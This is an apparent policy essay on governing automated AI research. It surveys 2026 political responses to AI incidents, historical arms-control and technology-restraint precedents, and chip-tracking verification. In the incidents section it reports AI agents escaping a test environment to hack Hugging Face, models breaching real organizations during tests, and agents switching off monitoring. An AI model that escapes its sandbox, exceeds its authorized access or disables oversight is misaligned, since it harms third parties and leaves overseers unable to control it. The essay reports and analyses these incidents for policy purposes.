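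Visible damage can also get stalled legislation passed. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Public outrage ended what Birkland calls a fourteen-year logjam, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

Governments can also focus on one threat at the expense of others. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism, and Birkland thinks this focus helped erode the disaster management that failed during Hurricane Katrina.

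These findings suggest that an accident inside an AI company, with no deaths and nothing to photograph, would have less effect than an oil spill. They also suggest that a lot would depend on whether someone had already drafted a law.

### The incidents of 2026

In mid-July, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, the harm stayed small partly because the agents happened to have that goal. This fits the researchers' definition of a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance.

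On July 30 Anthropic reported that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The OpenAI incident is the most relevant to automated research because it involved the company's own working systems.

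People have read these events in both of the ways that Tinsley and her colleagues describe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of OpenAI's culture and "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, considers talk of AI "kill switches" premature because, he argues, AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, but he does want mandatory monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

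### What Washington did before the elections

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But they had almost no time left to pass one before the November elections. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). That month the Senate blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have made developers install an emergency shutdown.

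Investigators could act without a new law. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its inquiry is poor evidence that the government responded to that warning.

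The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Earlier that month, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left future regulation possible, but that Trump has encouraged the industry to practice "self-policing".

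His administration had also worked against binding state rules. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, though AI may not have been the reason he won.

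The same administration moved quickly on a different AI problem. On October 29 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centers abroad, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A week later it restricted exports to the businesswoman's former employer and six other companies. The scandal involved a foreign rival and had an obvious remedy, and officials already had the legal power to act, none of which was true of the break-in at Hugging Face.

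### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Before the vote, Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so a united Democratic party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. It would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster.

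Wiblin sees four things Congress can do anyway:

- It can pass measures that Republicans also support. He lists protecting models from theft and tighter controls on chip exports, and thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might also qualify.
- It can attach provisions to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill.
- Senators can hold up nominees for posts that deal with AI.
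- Committees can hold hearings and make company staff answer questions under oath.

Hearings may be the most useful of these for automated research, because they don't need the president's signature. Committees could ask the companies for figures on internal research that economists couldn't find, such as how much they spend on running AI researchers. Wiblin also wants Congress to ask Anthropic for its evidence that further recursive self-improvement is safe.

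Legislation will be harder. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to assess incidents as they happen. Having members who already understand the subject should help when the next incident occurs.

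### What the polls asked

Most Americans seem uneasy about the speed of AI development. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast". Wiblin cites similar figures without naming the pollsters. In those, 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while about four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if this slows development. The question about safety rules is more informative than the others because it includes a trade-off.

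Other results are weaker evidence. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, found that 81% of voters wanted candidates "who support AI safety", but few people would say they opposed safety. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two, so some may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the result.

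None of these questions covered research inside companies. A large majority for safety rules gives Congress a reason to act, but it doesn't show whether voters would prefer audits, a waiting period or a ban.

### Laws that reach inside the company

California had a binding law before these events. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. New York and Illinois have since copied the law, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), and New York's version takes effect in January 2027.

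SB 53 is less effective at catching near misses. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but three of the four kinds require an injury, death or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents that switch off monitoring might fall under the fourth kind, but developers might not have to report a break-in that begins during a test and injures nobody.

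Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, also uses much older law. He alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category long applied to things like pollution, and that its promises about safety broke the state's law against unfair competition. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, court-ordered monitoring and secure testing. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could also count many more violations, such as one for each customer misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fine, because it would apply before the models are released.

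OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is also a reason for a rule that covers every lab.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties can begin during training if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act generally excludes a model used only for a company's internal processes, provided that use doesn't affect people's rights or supply a product to others. A developer that used its best automated researcher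 only internally could therefore argue that the law does not apply to that model.

European legislators have also postponed parts of the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay makes little difference to automated research.

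China has binding rules too, but they mainly protect the public from AI services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI expressly exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. New rules on AI that imitates human companions, which took effect on July 15, 2026, do not change this.

### Talks between governments

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two governments also expect to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents announced no major breakthrough when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military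 decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A more basic problem is that a government can only pass on a warning it has received. OpenAI took from May to July to understand what its own agents' unauthorized messages meant. Unless companies must report such incidents promptly, governments may end up using the channel to share news the press has already reported.

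Britain has made the most explicit statement about automated research. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good.

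The British government's own experts had alarmed Burnham. Its AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute can give such advice partly because it is well funded. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much.

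Leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, which Burnham himself considers too long to wait. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double three times before then. G20 agreements are also not legally binding. His government rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords had asked him to back (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

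### Slow by one clock, fast by another

| Measure | Force in early December 2026 | Does it reach automated research inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Yes, through reports on internal use, but it doesn't limit the research |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January | Probably much as in California |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Undecided | Yes, if the court orders changes to testing |
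| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Partly; purely internal models may escape |
| China's rules on generative AI | Binding | No, unless the company offers the service to the public |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Possibly, through auditors |
| US-China dialogue | Voluntary | Only if a government learns of an incident and passes it on |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed and voluntary | That is one of its aims |

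A pessimist can point out that almost five months after the break-in, the United States had passed no federal law in response, and the Senate had rejected even an emergency shutdown measure. The length of task that AI can complete would have more than doubled in that time at the faster of the recent rates. The new agreements between governments and companies are all voluntary.

Five months is very short, however, by the usual standards of politics. Congress took seventeen months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though the oil had covered a coastline. After a break-in that most people could not see, the president met the industry's leaders and signed an accord, two rival powers agreed to exchange warnings, a state sued, and AI became an election issue. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic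 about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

The warnings have clearly drawn attention, but they have not yet led to binding limits. The table is also evidence that governments can act before a disaster. Legislators acted on forecasts when the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. These laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks, which is much easier to agree on than stopping profitable research.

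Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to produce a majority large enough to override Trump. He expects the politics after such an event to be angrier, with more lawmakers who know little about AI, and he wants people to draft good legislation now. Birkland's work supports this advice. The earthquake experts got more done on prevention after a disaster because they had organized before it. But a plan that depends on a shock works only if the shock is large enough to change votes and small enough to recover from.

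## What earlier dangerous technologies show

The shock of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 changed policy. Within a year the United States offered to give up a weapon that no other country had, but the offer failed. Comparing that offer with attempts to control biological weapons, genetic engineering and ozone-destroying chemicals gives some idea of when people manage to restrain a dangerous technology.

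### The Baruch Plan and what followed

The offer began with a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In March 1946 they proposed that an international authority own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, because they did not think inspecting national plants would be enough. Countries could still have nuclear power stations under license. The authority would spread its own plants across countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system broke down.

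President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, leave punishment to each country's laws and keep the veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

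Even better diplomats would still have had to decide which side went first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, the state of its research and its supply of uranium, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet program. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since several American generals favored a preventive attack, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one.

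Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union much wanted a deal on nuclear weapons. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

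Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer policymaking probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally strong powers, which could have reached a symmetrical bargain more easily. AI may be more promising in this respect, since its leading developers are much closer to equal than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. But in the model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, close competitors take the greatest risks.

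Governments then added weaker controls one at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, a partial ban on nuclear tests followed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

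International nuclear inspectors learned partly from failure. Until 1991 they mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. After the Gulf War exposed it, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up rules for broader inspections, though these apply only in countries that accept them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

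Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this where the aim is to stop a technology from spreading. Partial controls did much less to restrain the countries already in the lead, whose combined arsenals grew to around 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to those countries.

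### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 parties to the convention. The convention has no system for checking compliance, partly because biological weapons programs are hard to identify. A factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

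The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, in military laboratories and in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

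Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States had a secret program too, until he visited American sites in 1991. Some Soviet leaders may simply have wanted an advantage. But even those who would have preferred mutual restraint had no way to confirm that the Americans had stopped, so they lacked the trust that an assurance game requires.

Diplomats spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose defensive research and trade secrets without catching determined cheats. Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's evidence involve much the same trade-off between secrecy and trust.

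Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented biological attack by one state on another in the first fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty may have helped, but germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side. Armies might have avoided them anyway, so the convention is a weak test of whether a ban can hold back a technology that states badly want.

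### The pause before Asilomar

Recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms, is the closest precedent for a voluntary pause in AI. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a possibly cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, writes that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to friends and dropped the experiment. His restraint was admirable, but he gave up little, because he went on with a different experiment that interested him more and contributed to his Nobel Prize.

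By 1973 a new method had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. According to slides by Baltimore (2022), one of the scientists involved, the academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and put together a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of experiment. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied, including those who disagreed.

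In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They decided that riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the lab, and that a few experiments would remain off limits. The organizers doubted until the end that the meeting would agree on anything, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against their document. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and made its grants conditional on following them. Companies that received no grants followed the guidelines voluntarily.

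The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the research was fairly safe. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that early local regulation around Boston helped make the modern biotechnology industry possible there.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause but poor evidence that their precautions would have worked, because the feared dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than the scientists believed. To illustrate the problem, Grace uses the example of an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Better procedures that halve the chance of escape would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they would delay that by about a month.

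The organizers also kept military uses off the agenda. Cobb notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, who would have understood that threat better than most attendees. The Soviet biological weapons program was already recruiting molecular biologists to apply the new techniques, and a voluntary pause among scientists who knew one another could not stop that.

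### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. They later agreed to phase it out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances it covers.

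Ozone depletion shared two difficulties with climate change. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) points out that ozone-depleting chemicals, like greenhouse gases, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can make significant progress on either problem alone. But in the late 1980s the US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were well over $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

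Some countries had less to gain, so the treaty also had to change their incentives. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett, who helped run the climate experiment with uncertain thresholds, credits this part of its design, emphasizing its credible sanctions, its system for enforcing compliance and its clear goal. Members could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country loses little trade by staying out of a treaty like this when it has few members, but loses so much once most of the market belongs that it does better to join. The threat was believable because members that carried it out also stopped factories from moving to countries without limits.

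The trade restrictions could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does best by cooperating if enough others do. Substitutes also made restraint cheaper, and large chemical companies could expect to profit from selling them. From 1990, a shared fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect, although some economists argued that voluntary treaties like it only write down what countries would have done anyway. The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air measurements later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell.

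Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, says the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change worked in the wrong order, because they chose targets for cutting emissions before considering whether countries had reasons to join and comply. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew. Copying the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be difficult. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so strong restrictions would also hurt the countries imposing them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that such restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

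Members of an AI agreement could sell advanced chips only to countries that joined, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't. This would work as long as members controlled the supply, but China is developing its own chips. Restraint would also be expensive, as it is with climate change, because automated research could be valuable to nearly every industry. An agreement that restricts one practice, such as letting a new model work immediately on its successor, might be easier to enforce than a limit on AI progress as a whole.

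### Technologies that people declined

People have also held back from technologies without a treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. Its examples of restraint include human cloning and a strep A vaccine. US regulators barred human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939.

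Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studies cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects them, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in the three it has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
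- Nuclear power that some countries declined to build might have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives annually.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers with Covid-19 might have sped up vaccines enough to save 100,000 to a million lives and at least $1 trillion.

These figures measure value to society, which can be much larger than the gain that tempts any one decision-maker. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, earlier Covid vaccines would have saved many lives but might not have earned their manufacturers much more. It is unclear whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

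Geoengineering may be the best of the three cases. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so a country that received 1% of the benefits could cover the full cost. But most of those benefits are decades away, and any government that tried it might be blamed for any drought that followed. Grace also admits that some of the weapons on her list may not have been useful. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled about 160 possible cases of technological delay or restraint, but says many need much more investigation.

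A developer can capture the value of automated research much more easily, by selling the results or using them to improve its next model. So the cases on these lists don't show that companies will resist such a direct temptation.

Earlier dangerous technologies show how social pressure works. AI Impacts thinks an executive who defied nuclear safety rules would risk much more than a fine, because people would see the defiance as villainous. Such norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on using nuclear power slowed its development, because engineers had fewer chances to learn from building plants. An AI company can keep learning from internal deployment, so limits on public use might slow its progress much less.

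### The conditions compared

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few, because a bomb takes a large industrial effort | Potentially many, because small laboratories can work on germs | Few at first, because the field was new | Few producers, because CFCs came from large factories | Few for now, because frontier models need huge data centers |
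| Visible inputs | Fairly good, because uranium plants are large | Poor, because vaccines need the same equipment | Fair, because scientists applied for grants and published results | Good, because air samples reveal emissions | Mixed, because data centers are visible but the work inside them is not |
| Cost of restraint | High for rivals, lower for countries with a nuclear ally | Low for nuclear powers, which had a stronger weapon | Low, because the pause lasted months | Low compared with the benefits to health | High, because developers could lose revenue and states could lose military strength |
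| Agreement on the harm | Strong after Hiroshima | Strong, because people already feared disease | Partial, because leading biologists disagreed | Strong after the ozone hole | Weak, because experts dispute how likely a disaster is |
| Substitutes | Partial, through allies and conventional forces | Good, because armies had other weapons | Good, because safer experiments were available | Good, because industry developed replacements | Partial, because existing models are useful but may lose to better ones |
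| Penalties for cheating | Uneven, because sanctions did not stop North Korea | Weak, because complaints go to a Security Council with vetoes | Fairly good, because scientists could lose grants | Good, because outsiders lost trade | Weak, because no agreement limits the research |
| Time for trial and error | Decades, with dangerous near misses | Decades, because no large biological war occurred | Enough, because the feared dangers did not appear | Enough, because damage built up slowly | Unknown, and short if research speeds up sharply |

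The table has more conditions than cases, so it can't show how much each condition matters. Zaidi and Dafoe have the same problem even with their single case, because one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore rely more on how people made decisions than on whether control succeeded, and the same approach suits the other histories.

The Soviet Union cheated on the germ weapons ban on a huge scale, even though most people agreed about the harm and a country with nuclear weapons should have had little to lose by complying. Nuclear inspections have achieved more, even though the temptation to cheat is greater. This suggests that having little to lose and agreeing about the danger aren't enough when cheating is hard to see and punish. How well inspectors could see automated research depends on tools that governments have yet to agree on.

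The small number of actors is the condition most favorable to governing automated research, though that number could grow as training gets cheaper. The least favorable condition is how much actors would give up by holding back. Sanctions could discourage cheating, and better evidence could increase agreement about the harm, but governments can do little to make a lead in AI less valuable to a rival.

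### The record that survivors can read

Historians can study only the dangerous technologies that civilization survived. Suppose that each of four technologies had a 20% chance of ending civilization. The chance of surviving all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Surviving historians would see four survivals out of four, just as they would if the risk had been almost zero. A clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, although how much less depends on the other evidence about the risks.

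Near misses are useful evidence because people survive them and can study them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the exhausted captain of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and by most accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. An estimate of how well nuclear control has worked should include episodes like this as well as the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

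Other kinds of selection distort the record too. Successful secret programs may never be discovered, and without defectors the Soviet Union might have appeared to comply with the ban on germ weapons. Undiscovered violations make treaties seem more effective than they are. But a technology that people chose not to develop leaves few traces, so restraint may be more common than it appears. Researchers also tend to choose famous cases such as Asilomar and Montreal, which are probably not typical.

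### What the four positions can claim

Most countries capable of making nuclear weapons have chosen not to, despite failures of governance that pessimists can fairly cite. The Baruch Plan had official American backing just after World War II, but it failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept the risk of going first. A government can also sign a treaty and then break it on a vast scale.

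Those who expect institutions to adapt have good evidence that people can improve a weak agreement. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol, the NIH adjusted its guidelines, and nuclear inspectors gained new powers. But Iraq's nuclear weapons program came to light 34 years after the International Atomic Energy Agency opened, and institutions may not have that long to learn how to govern AI.

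The 1974 moratorium is the best precedent for pacing. It held for about seven months without a law, covered specific experiments, and gave scientists time to organize a conference to reconsider it. But nobody had to give up a trillion-dollar business, so a longer or more expensive pause would probably need penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI controls, cites the arms talks of the 1970s as proof that even bitter rivals can cooperate. That is fair, but the agreements did not reduce existing arsenals, so they are better evidence that rivals can limit a race than that they can stop one.

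People who fear strong control can point to the calls for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, which would itself have caused enormous harm. They can also cite the long ban on strep A trials and AI Impacts' estimate that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold. Recombinant DNA is a counterexample, because the NIH loosened its rules as the evidence improved. It could do so safely because scientists could learn from small experiments. Nobody yet knows whether automated research will allow that.

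## Whether automated research can be seen and checked

Air measurements exposed the factories in eastern China that kept emitting a banned CFC. An AI data center can also be detected, by its heavy electricity use and its heat, but these show only that its chips are busy. To tell whether a company is observing a waiting period or a limit on capability, a regulator or rival has to know what the chips are doing. In an assurance game, a company that can't check whether its rivals are holding back has little reason to hold back itself.

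### Research without a product

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI companies may only ever deploy their best systems internally. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their job may be worth more to the company if it is used in-house than if it is sold. Keeping the system private also hides its abilities from competitors.

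Testing public products would miss AI systems that companies use only internally. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that a dishonest developer might recognize a test and fake the results, and that a model's answers don't reveal how the company trained it. Public release also brings scrutiny that often leads companies to fix problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use lacks this pressure.

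Existing law may cover more than it seems to, including AI that developers use only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use. But the Institute for Progress says that developers don't have to disclose most of the information that would show how far they have automated research, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed.

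Two bills in Congress would require more. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and say whether it involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report an internal model that had shown, without being prompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.

Progress that comes from better methods is especially hard to see. The Institute for Progress says the efficiency of training may be growing at least tenfold every year. A company could therefore make a large advance with the same chips it had last year, and an inspector who only counted chips would miss it.

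### Counting chips and finding data centers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the work that a company or state declared happen as described? Did that work follow the rules? Do the declarations cover everything the known data centers did? Are there any hidden data centers? A cheater would target whichever check was easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

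Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory these processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and follow it to a data center.

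But millions of chips are already in use. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers identified sites that hold only 15% of the chips.

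Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. How well they work depends mainly on the sites' cooling equipment, as this table shows. Sizes are in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
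| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

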